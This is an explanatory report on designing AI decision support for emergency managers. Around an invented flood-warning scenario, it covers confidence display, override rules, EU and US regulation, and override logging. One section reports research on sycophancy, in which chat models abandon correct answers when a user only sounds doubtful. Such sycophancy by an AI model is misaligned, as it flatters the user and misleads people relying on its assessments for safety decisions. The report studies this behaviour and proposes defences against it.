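Showing a probability alone is of limited help. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the AI's probabilities with its answers recovered from wrong advice more often than people who saw only the answers (35.0% against 27.5%), but they agreed with correct advice less often (55.0% against 62.5%). The AI was right 60% of the time, so the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. The probabilities seem to have made people more sceptical in general without helping them much to tell good advice from bad.

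Confidence scores from different systems can mislead people who compare them. When the AI teammates in the trivia tournament disagreed, teams that chose by confidence score were right 54.5% of the time, though there were only about 11 such cases. Teams that used their own subject knowledge were right 90.9% of the time. One system's 93% may mean something quite different from another's 87%, because each system's designers decided how to calculate its score.

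*LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (2026) argues that crisis reports should state how much confidence each claim deserves, because early claims are often fragmented, exaggerated or contradictory. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which stating uncertainty helped people notice unreliable advice.

In the creek example, the screen could show a track record beside each assessment. The coordinator could read "5%: the road flooded on 10 of 200 nights with this forecast" and see what the number refers to and whether it has been accurate. The volunteer's record can take the same form. If nobody has kept one, the screen should show that there is no record rather than display a made-up score for her.

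### Which conflicts deserve an interruption

On a busy night the software might find dozens of differences between the forecasts and the field reports. Sorting them by size is the obvious approach, but size was a poor guide in Tan and colleagues' study of peer review. In the simplest version of their mathematics, the value of asking a person about one item is

value ∝ (effect on the outcome)² × (variation in people's judgements that the AI does not predict)

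Suppose the model always puts the creek 20 centimetres lower than the volunteer's measuring post does. The gap is large but constant, so the software can add 20 centimetres and nobody needs to check. The model also assumes that the culvert is clear every night, and the volunteer usually agrees. The average gap there is small, but the model can't identify the few nights when debris blocks the culvert. The coordinator should send her one deputy there, because a blockage can flood the only road.

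In the peer-review data, when only two aspects of each paper were checked, predictions of its average score were less accurate if those aspects were chosen for the largest expected disagreement rather than by the formula. The difference was 0.08 to 0.14 points on a ten-point scale. Predictions using all ten human judgements were still off by about half a point.

The formula can miss rare but serious problems. It never selected ethics as an aspect to check, because fewer than 4% of the reviews mentioned it and there was little variation to measure. An emergency screen that relied on the formula would leave out rare hazards for the same reason. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which matters people will always assess. A county could rule that reports of trapped people, or of water already on an evacuation route, always interrupt, whatever value the formula calculates.

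For other conflicts, the software could interrupt only when a report might change the decision and the time to act is running out. If the model puts the chance of a flood at 5%, a strong warning raises it above the county's 10% threshold, so an alert is justified. If the model puts it at 1%, the same warning raises it to about 6%, and the report could wait in a visible queue. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule in emergency work. When the threshold for interrupting is low, most alerts can be false, as happened with Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest alert, which appeared unprompted.

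### Accept, reject or check

A fair screen would require a short reason for either accepting or rejecting the model's rating, such as "seen at the site" or "same gauge as the model". If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a paragraph of explanation, tired people will probably accept. But rejecting shouldn't be effortless either, because people can reject good advice. Participants in the used-car experiment rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of decisions, and about two-thirds of those rejections were wrong.

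The software should also offer a third choice, to hold the decision and check. People rarely do this unprompted once AI advice is available. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could answer questions or suspend judgement. In one study, 17% suspended judgement without access to AI advice, and 1% did so when they could ask for it. Offering money for correct answers did not significantly change either figure.

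A "check first" button should therefore be as prominent as the other two. To keep people from using it to put off the decision, the software should require a name, a time for the report and an action to take if no report arrives.

### When a language model summarises the reports

A language model that condenses sixty field messages into half a page can hide a conflict before any of these features can show it. Several studies suggest that unusual views are especially likely to be hidden. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI would change their lives, and had language models summarise them. Every model represented the views of people who considered themselves in the minority less well than those of everyone else.

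Whether a summary includes a message depends on more than the message's importance. Language models don't attend equally to every part of a long text, so *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that a summary of a debate may under-represent some speakers because of when they spoke. *ARC* (2025) tested models' summaries of long documents and found that they left out important arguments in every subject and with every model.

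Kumar's study comes closest to emergency work. He had two DeepSeek models write 261 situation reports from social media posts about five disasters, and compared them with 121 professional reports. For Cyclone Idai, the best set of machine reports covered the expected topics about as fully as the professional ones, scoring 0.827 out of 1 against 0.821. But in the three disasters with the most data, the machine reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day. In all five disasters, they also included their date and issuing organisation less often.

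Most of those official figures were never in the posts, so a better model could not have found them. A coordinator reading a well-organised summary could not tell what was missing. Kumar advises treating such drafts as unverified and checking their figures, dates and sources instead of their headings.

None of these studies tested whether a summary would include one urgent message from a batch with sixty routine ones. A county can test this by adding a message like the volunteer's to a batch from an old storm, asking for a summary twenty times and counting how often the warning appears. It should repeat the test with the message at the beginning, middle and end of the batch.

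Better instructions to the language model may help. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that having a model first work out how common each opinion is can improve coverage of minority views, though less reliably in small models. The lower reliability matters to an office that keeps a small model on a laptop in case the internet fails. A safer method is for the duty officer to tick a box marked "disagrees with the forecast", after which ordinary software, rather than the language model, copies the message word for word to the top of the summary.

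### When a language model gives way

A language model can also hide a conflict by changing its answer to suit the user. Suppose the coordinator asks a chat assistant about the creek and it answers, correctly given its data, that the risk is low. She types "Are you sure?", and it replies that the risk is high. She has given it no information about the creek, but the model and the volunteer now seem to agree. A coordinator reluctant to wake anyone could just as easily get it to change its answer from high to low.

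Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy and usually measure it by challenging answers they know to be correct. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), for instance, uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answers correctly. The user then objects, with wording as blunt as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and the researchers count how often the model changes its answer.

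According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" has led chat models to drop a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites one study in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. These figures come from tests published in 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to how often current models change their answers when questioned.

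Newer work shows that the problem persists, but the results are mixed. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that all three models tested gave way more often under several rounds of pressure than under one. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a 2026 study in which training a model to follow instructions mainly made it less likely to give way.

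A model should change its answer when the coordinator reports that water is running over the lane, but not when she only sounds doubtful. Buyers should test for both behaviours. The screen can help by taking the 5% directly from the flood model and keeping the assistant's first answer, with its time, next to any later one. If the answer changes, the screen should show which new fact came in between. If no new fact came in, the coordinator should ignore the change.

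### A screen for the creek

The following screen is invented, like the creek. It opens at 9.03 p.m., just after the duty officer has logged the volunteer's call. The top of the screen shows the decision, "Wake forty households?", and a clock with 22 minutes left. The volunteer expects water on the road at about 10.15, and clearing the settlement takes fifty minutes, so the evacuation has to start by 9.25.

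The screen first shows the volunteer's report in her own words, with a button to call her back. After the coordinator selects what they would do based on that report alone, the rest of the screen opens.

| | Volunteer | Flood model |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Creek will cover the road by about 10.15 p.m. | "Safe": 5% chance of water on the road by morning |
| Evidence | Sound of the water at the culvert, 8.55 p.m.; has not used the gauge | Rain forecast, 6 p.m.; river gauge, 8.45 p.m. |
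| Not covered | Rain still to fall upstream | The culvert; any change to the ground since the 2023 survey |
| Record | Warned before 6 of 10 floods and on 100 of 1,000 dry nights | Road flooded on 10 of 200 nights with this forecast |
| What would change it | A clear culvert and falling water | A sharp rise at the gauge, or a wetter rain forecast |
| Next update | Call back at 9.15 p.m. | 10 p.m., too late for this decision |

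Below the two columns, the screen shows the combined chance of 24% and the county's threshold of 10%. It also lists the next check. A deputy can reach the culvert by 9.15 and report by 9.20, five minutes before the evacuation has to start.

The screen has three buttons of equal size, labeled "Evacuate", "Do not evacuate" and "Check first". If the coordinator presses the third, she enters who is going to check, and the software sets an alarm for 9.20. It also displays a reminder to warn the sheriff now, because the coordinator may have no power to order the evacuation herself. If the deputy hasn't reported by 9.20, the screen displays an instruction to ask for the evacuation to begin.

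The coordinator might still make the wrong choice. But with this screen she could see that the model has no data on the culvert, that the volunteer has not simply repeated the gauge reading, and that waiting for the next forecast would amount to deciding not to evacuate.

### The cost of extra steps

Someone who has worked a flood might reasonably object that a coordinator has no time for forms. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the designs that most reduced overreliance were often the ones users found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Hou and colleagues cite research showing that medical staff in emergencies often disregard tools that seem slow or awkward. If people learn to click through a forced step, it takes up their time without giving any protection.

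The burden depends on how often the steps appear. If logging a first judgement takes 20 seconds, doing it for all 60 messages in a night would take 20 minutes, but doing it only for three conflicts that could change a decision would take one minute. The software should therefore not add these steps to routine reports.

Practice also matters. Hou and colleagues describe a simulated cardiac emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, recall of the case and overall performance got worse. A coordinator who has drilled with the screen may find it easy to use during a flood, but probably won't if they are seeing it for the first time. The paramedics' poor recall is also a reason for the software to record who reported what and when.

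Few of these designs have been through a trial in emergency work.

| Design | Where tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert that appears unasked | Live emergency calls, Copenhagen | No clear benefit |
| Advice when the dispatcher asks for it | Live ambulance dispatch, Sweden | Modest benefit, statistically fragile |
| User must think first | Experiments outside emergency work | Mixed |
| Separate verdicts shown | Online, used cars | More trust in right and wrong advice |
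| Explanations | Used cars, LSAT questions, nurse scheduling | Mixed |
| Conflicts ranked by their value to the decision | Old peer reviews | Better than ranking by size |
| Age and gaps of data shown | No experiment found | Unknown |

A few studies examine work more like the coordinator's, but none reproduces that job. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested displays for time-critical medicine with 35 clinicians, 10 of them from emergency medicine, but it used written patient cases and a simulated AI. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (2025) used a web survey to present disaster scenarios to 61 people, only 12 of whom worked in rescue or relief.

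A county could test its own screen during its regular exercises. It could show half the staff the merged score and half the two columns, make the model wrong in some scenarios and the volunteer wrong in others, and record how many decisions were correct and how long each took. The scenarios need both kinds of error, because a screen that only made people distrust the model would score well if the model were always wrong.

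## Who may override, and how overrides are recorded and judged

The coordinator's screen for the creek has a button marked "Evacuate", but the county has to decide whether she may press it when the rating is "safe". If she needs approval from a supervisor who is asleep, her 22 minutes may run out before he answers the phone. A standing rule can settle this before the wet season. The rule could let the local commander decide, make the model's output the default, let either the commander or the model raise the alarm, or fix the triggers in advance.

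### The local commander decides

Under this rule, the incident commander makes the final decision and everything from the operations centre is advice. This fits how American agencies already divide the work, with command at the scene and support elsewhere. It also allows quick decisions by someone who can see the water and will be close to it if the decision is wrong.

The main objection is that being on site helps with only some judgements. A commander at the culvert can see the blockage but not the rain still falling upstream. In Wayanad, many people misread the danger even though they lived below the slopes.

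The rule also leaves much unsettled. At nine in the evening there is no incident at the creek yet, so there is no incident commander, and the volunteer has no rank. If a deputy arrives and disagrees with her, the rule seems to favour the deputy, who may never have seen the creek in flood. A narrower rule is easier to defend. Under it, a commander may always pull a crew out or hold it back, whatever the model predicts, but has no automatic right to override forecasts for places he can't see.

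### The model's output stands unless someone gives a reason

The case for this rule is strongest in dispatch rooms, where the person and the model often work from the same phone call and the model has sometimes done better than the person. The rule makes it more likely that two callers with the same symptoms get the same response, and the written reasons give the agency a record to learn from. The child-maltreatment hotline that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied had a similar rule, and it did not stop staff from resisting wrong scores.

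A default takes effect when nobody does anything. At the creek, "safe" means that forty households stay in bed, so a duty officer who does nothing because they are busy or timid, or because they never get the volunteer's call, has still followed the rule. Anyone who disagrees has to justify it in writing, where "the water sounds wrong" looks weak.

A county can soften this by accepting a reason of a few words and by treating the model's alarms differently from its "safe" ratings. An alarm could stand until someone overrides it, while a "safe" rating would stop being the default as soon as someone who has been to the creek reports danger.

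### Either may raise the alarm, and both must agree to stand down

This rule protects people against a source that misses a flood. Suppose the model warns of 80% of floods and raises a false alarm on 5% of dry nights, while the volunteer warns of 60% and raises a false alarm on 10%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that a miss by one is no more likely when the other has missed too. Then:

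hit rate if either is enough = 1 − (0.20 × 0.40) = 92%

false-alarm rate if either is enough = 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

hit rate if both are needed = 0.80 × 0.60 = 48%

false-alarm rate if both are needed = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

The increase from 80% to 92% is less worthwhile than it looks once the number of nights is taken into account. The table is based on an assumed 10 floods and 1,000 dry nights, and on the county's view that one missed flood is as bad as nine needless evacuations.

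| The county evacuates when | Floods caught, of 10 | Needless evacuations | Total cost, in needless evacuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volunteer warns | 6 | 100 | 136 |
| The model warns | 8 | 50 | 68 |
| Either warns | 9.2 | 145 | 152 |
| Both warn | 4.8 | 5 | 52 |

On these figures, the county would do better never to evacuate, which would cost 90, than to evacuate whenever either source warns. Compared with following the model alone, evacuating on either warning catches 1.2 more floods but adds 95 false alarms, or about 79 for each extra flood. The rule would suit a place that floods more often. If the road flooded on one wet night in ten, the rule would add about seven false alarms for each extra flood caught, which the county would accept.

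These figures differ from the 24% that persuaded the coordinator to evacuate because her model had given a 5% chance of flooding that night, while the model in this example outputs only "alarm" or "safe". Its "safe" nights include hundreds on which a flood was hardly possible, so when the volunteer warns on a "safe" night, water covers the road only about once in 80 times. A standing rule that uses alarms alone therefore discards useful information.

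The mistakes are also unlikely to be fully independent. If the volunteer catches only floods that the model also catches, perhaps because she watches the same gauge, acting whenever either one warns of a flood still gives a hit rate of 80%, and she adds only false alarms.

The rule works much better for first steps that take little effort. Either source could be enough to send a deputy to the culvert. On these figures, that would happen on about one wet night in seven. The decision to evacuate would then depend on the combined chance and the county's threshold.

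There is a separate reason to require both sources to agree before an evacuation ends. A "safe" rating that was wrong at nine is a poor basis for sending people home at half past ten, so someone who can see the creek should confirm that it has dropped. But if the volunteer has gone to bed or lost her signal, nobody can end the evacuation. The rule needs a time limit, after which a named official may end the evacuation and record why.

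### Triggers fixed before the event

Humanitarian agencies have gone furthest in settling the argument in advance. In what they call anticipatory action, an agency agrees on a forecast threshold, a list of actions and a sum of money before the season starts. If the forecast passes the threshold, the agency releases the money without further debate.

Bangladesh used such a plan in July 2020. Preparations began when a global river model showed a better than even chance of a one-in-five-year flood. The United Nations' emergency fund released about $5 million after the national flood centre also forecast, five days ahead, that the Jamuna River would rise at least 85 centimetres above its danger level at one gauge. More than 20,000 families received cash around the time the water arrived. A later evaluation found them 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating than similar families the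 programme had not reached. The programme did not assign the cash at random, so some of that gap may have other causes. The forecasts came from conventional river models, so this case is not evidence about machine learning.

The best argument for fixed triggers is that people set them when they are calm. They can test a threshold against past years to see how often it would have triggered action. Fixed triggers also make it harder for an official to delay for fear of looking foolish, or for a politician to insist that his own district go first.

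A fixed trigger cannot account for a fact that its designers left out, as Malawi's drought insurance showed in 2016. The government had paid about $4.7 million for coverage from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency. The payout depended on a formula that used satellite rainfall estimates to calculate how much maize had failed and how many people this would affect. After a disastrous season, the formula produced an estimate of about 21,000 people, too few for any payout. Assessments in the country found that more than six million people needed food aid.

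To resolve the dispute over the total, investigators asked farmers what they had planted. Many had switched to a maize that grew faster than the formula assumed and needed rain at different times. With the right maize, the formula produced a payout of about $8 million, but the agency announced it in November, seven months after the president had declared a disaster. This insurance responded to rain that had already failed to fall, so it was not strictly a forecast trigger, and the formula was not machine learning. A learned model with a fixed threshold would have the same weakness, since the missing information was what farmers had planted.

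A trigger can also be set slightly beyond the level an event reaches, as the limit for stopping work was at the tunnel site in Kalladi. A county could address both problems by adding a local observation to the trigger, such as "or water seen above the second fence post", and by naming someone who may act early if the trigger seems to be missing something.

Several of the emergency managers who spoke to Greenberg and Anderson wanted an AI tool that would compare an agency's plans with incoming reports and quickly identify a trigger for action. Such a tool could keep a tired planner from overlooking a trigger already in the plan. But if a language model works out a new threshold during a flood, the agency loses the main advantage of a fixed trigger, because nobody has tested the new threshold or agreed to it.

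For the creek, a sensible combination of these rules would let either source start a check, use the printed card and a fixed threshold to decide on evacuation, and require a short reason for departing from the card in either direction. Commanders would keep the power to protect their crews. These rules don't depend on who may issue a public alert, the question that confused the dispute in Wayanad.

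### What European law requires

The EU AI Act classes certain emergency tools as high-risk, including systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls and systems that dispatch or prioritise police, firefighters or medical aid. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

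None of these duties applies to emergency tools yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance harder than expected. The same law softened a duty that covers AI systems at every risk level. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

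Whether a flood model counts as high-risk depends on what its maker intends it to do. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include worked examples covering much of the software a coordinator might use.

| Tool | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Listens to emergency calls and helps the call-taker judge how serious they are | High-risk |
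| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Interprets flood or fire risk ahead of time to help place crews, with analysts and the commander confirming | Listed use, but exempt as a preparatory task |
| Models flood-prone areas or wildfire spread, with no link to dispatch | Outside the category |
| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | Outside the category |

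Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest alert would be high-risk under this reading, even though dispatchers were free to ignore it. The wildfire tool is high-risk although it only supports staff. Leaving the decision to a person is therefore not enough to take a system out of the high-risk category.

The exemption for preparatory tools is the weak spot because it assumes that analysts and a commander will evaluate the output, and people who are short of time often accept what they are given. *CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant part of the Act, shows that a maker claiming an exemption must document its assessment before selling the system and must also register. These records don't show how carefully anyone will check the output during an emergency.

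A European town's use of the creek's flood model would probably not count as high-risk so long as the model only forecasts. It could become high-risk if the town used the model's rating to dispatch rescue crews automatically. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives an AI system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the duties of its maker. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cannot settle such a case, because they are only a draft and state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

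The Act also doesn't specify which standing rule should decide whose judgement prevails, but it does require that someone be able to override the system. Letting a high-risk system's alarm block a stand-down indefinitely looks hard to reconcile with that requirement, because the person overseeing the system would not really be able to disregard its output.

### What US federal rules require

The closest American equivalent is the White House budget office memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as health, safety or critical infrastructure. It also lists uses presumed to qualify, including the safety-critical functions of emergency services. An official who thinks a listed use does not qualify must explain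 why in writing.

A federal agency must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor its performance, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where practicable, it must also build in a fail-safe. An independent reviewer inside the agency comments on the assessment, and a named person then signs to accept the risk. People affected by a decision should be able to appeal when appropriate, though an appeal is little help after a road has flooded.

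The memorandum's account of how risks arise also includes cases where an AI application "silently declines to take an action" and nobody notices that a decision was made. An example would be a "safe" rating that results in nobody waking a settlement's residents. Vought also accepts that some safety mechanisms have to act before a person could approve them, as long as the agency has worked out who is accountable.

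Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool, although a chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would raise overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that several departments had no updated public inventory after the deadline, including Homeland Security, which contains FEMA, and Commerce, which contains the National Weather Service. Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days. Without updated inventories, outsiders could not check whether either department was using unsafe tools.

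The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not apply to the county at the creek. But the county could adopt the best part of the federal rules at no cost by having a named person sign, before the wet season begins, for the decision to rely on the flood model.

### Who answers for a mistake

One guiding principle that Greenberg and Anderson drew from their workshops with practitioners is that public officials remain accountable for decisions based on AI outputs. On that view, the coordinator is as accountable for wrongly accepting a recommendation as for wrongly overriding one. She can cite the model's "safe" rating to explain her decision, but not to excuse it.

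That is fair only if she was in a position to decide otherwise. If the county bought a model with no data on the culvert, gave her no record of its errors and required a supervisor's approval to depart from it, much of the responsibility belongs to the people who made those choices. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system over which they had little control. The federal signature at least lets an inquiry find out who accepted the model's known weaknesses.

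In the United States, immunity laws often shield governments and officials from paying damages for judgement calls in an emergency, though the protection varies by state. Most coordinators are more likely to face an inquiry, bad headlines or the loss of their job than a court order to pay damages.

Following the AI can seem safer for an emergency coordinator's career. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it. A coordinator who expects to be judged this way has a reason to accept a "safe" rating, since she would expect less blame if she and the model were both wrong. She also has a reason to act on every alarm, even if many are false.

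Blame can also push people away from AI recommendations. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. A mayor who was mocked for evacuating a town because of a computer forecast may want to hear from an old fire chief next time. Someone who expects to be blamed whatever happens may prefer to be blamed for her own judgement rather than the computer's.

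Reassuring the public can expose officials to prosecution. Before an earthquake killed more than 300 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, officials had tried to calm residents alarmed by small tremors and by a local technician's predictions. His method, based on radon gas, had no accepted scientific basis. A court nevertheless convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter in 2012 over the reassurances. Two years later, an appeal court cleared the scientists and cut the official's sentence. No AI was involved, but a coordinator can learn from the case that deciding not to evacuate is different from telling the volunteer's neighbours that there is nothing to worry about.

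To judge any of these decisions fairly, an inquiry has to start from what the person knew at the time. If it looked only at whether the flood came, it would fault the coordinator for about three in four of the evacuations she orders at a 24% chance of flooding, even if she does everything right. She therefore needs a record of what she knew, made before anyone knew the outcome.

### What to write down

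A usable log has one entry for each conflict. The entry records the time, the model's output and version, the local report in the responder's own words, and the information available to the model and to the responder. It also records the decision, who made it and why, and the combined probability from both sources, if anyone calculated it. Staff later add the outcome, the evidence for it, and who checked it.

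The log has to include the conflicts in which the coordinator followed the model. Software usually records only overrides, because they require someone to click something. With that record alone, the county could count the mistaken overrides but couldn't find out how often its staff were wrong to follow the model.

Override records also have to last. The AI Act will require organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be enough for a dispatch room that handles thousands of calls. But for a creek that floods once in several years, the log has to remain usable under several coordinators and after at least one change of software.

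### Forty conflicts, and what they can tell

Here is an invented log of 40 conflicts over whether to evacuate the county's low-lying roads. "Flood" means that water covered the road, whether or not anyone was hurt.

| Conflict | Decision | Cases | Flood | No flood | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local warning, model "safe" | Evacuated (override) | 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Local warning, model "safe" | Stayed (acceptance) | 16 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
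| Model alarm, local "no danger" | Evacuated (acceptance) | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Model alarm, local "no danger" | Stayed (override) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The emergency office and the model's vendor could use the same log and still disagree about how many of the 16 overrides were right. The office might count every evacuation in which nobody died as a success. Adding the three nights when staff rightly ignored an alarm, it would report 15 out of 16, or 94%. The vendor might accept only the overrides that can be proved right from the log, which are the four evacuations before a flood and the same three ignored alarms. It would report 7 out of 16, or 44%.

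The gap comes mostly from the five evacuations with an unknown result. Even a successful evacuation can leave no evidence that it was needed. On some of those nights, a crew cleared the culvert while residents were leaving and the road stayed dry, but it might have stayed dry without the crew's work. On others, everyone had left and nobody went back to look.

Leaving out the unknown cases, 7 of 11 overrides were right (64%), compared with 13 of 17 acceptances (76%). This difference doesn't show that staff should override less, because the percentages give a needless night in the gymnasium the same weight as a flood while people are in bed.

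The county counts one missed flood as equal to nine needless evacuations. On that scale, the 11 overrides with known results total 12 units, from three needless evacuations and one missed flood. Following the model on those nights would have totaled 39, from three needless evacuations and four missed floods. The five overrides with unknown results cannot reverse this, because even if all five were needless evacuations, the total for overriding would rise only to 17.

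The acceptances are harder to judge. Where the result is known, following the model cost 20 units and overriding it would have cost 37. But on four nights staff ignored a local warning and nobody checked the road. If the road flooded on all four nights, following the model cost 56 units, and overriding it would still have cost 37. The log therefore supports the overrides fairly well but leaves the acceptances in doubt, so a county that reviewed only its overrides would leave out the decisions it understands less well.

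Knowing the results of only one choice can also distort the record of local responders. When staff acted on a local warning, the warning was right on 4 of the 7 nights with a known result, or 57%. When they didn't act, it was right on 2 of 12. Overall, local warnings were right on 6 of 19 nights, or 32%. The staff seem to have been good at picking which warnings to act on, but a county that learned the result only when it acted would think local warnings were usually right. Damage maps have this problem because inspectors see the houses they visit and seldom learn about those they skipped.

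Judging an emergency decision can depend heavily on what would have happened if officials had chosen differently. After floods killed about 135 people in Germany's Ahr valley in July 2021, prosecutors investigated the head of the district administration for negligent homicide over the late warnings and evacuations. They closed the case in 2024, partly because they could not prove that earlier action would have saved lives.

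Forty conflicts are also too few to measure precisely how often staff are right to override. They were right in 7 of 11 overrides, so their true success rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 89%. One county may need decades of records to narrow that range much, so neighbouring counties would have to keep their logs in the same form and combine them.

Better checking would help sooner. The county can decide in advance what counts as a flood and send someone to look after every conflict, including those in which it did nothing. A cheap camera on the lane would show whether it flooded on most of the nights that are now unknown. Inspectors working from a damage map can visit a few randomly chosen streets that the map shows as intact. When two options are about equally good, such as which of two similar streets to inspect first, an agency can choose at random and compare the results, as the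 Copenhagen and Swedish trials did with their alerts. It should not randomize an evacuation that the evidence clearly supports.

If supervisors use the override log to find and punish bad overrides, staff will learn to follow the model or leave the entry blank. American pilots who report their own unintentional errors to a confidential NASA system have long had some protection from penalties. A county could offer similar protection to coordinators who record their reasons before the outcome is known, and discipline only those who ignore a warning and record nothing.
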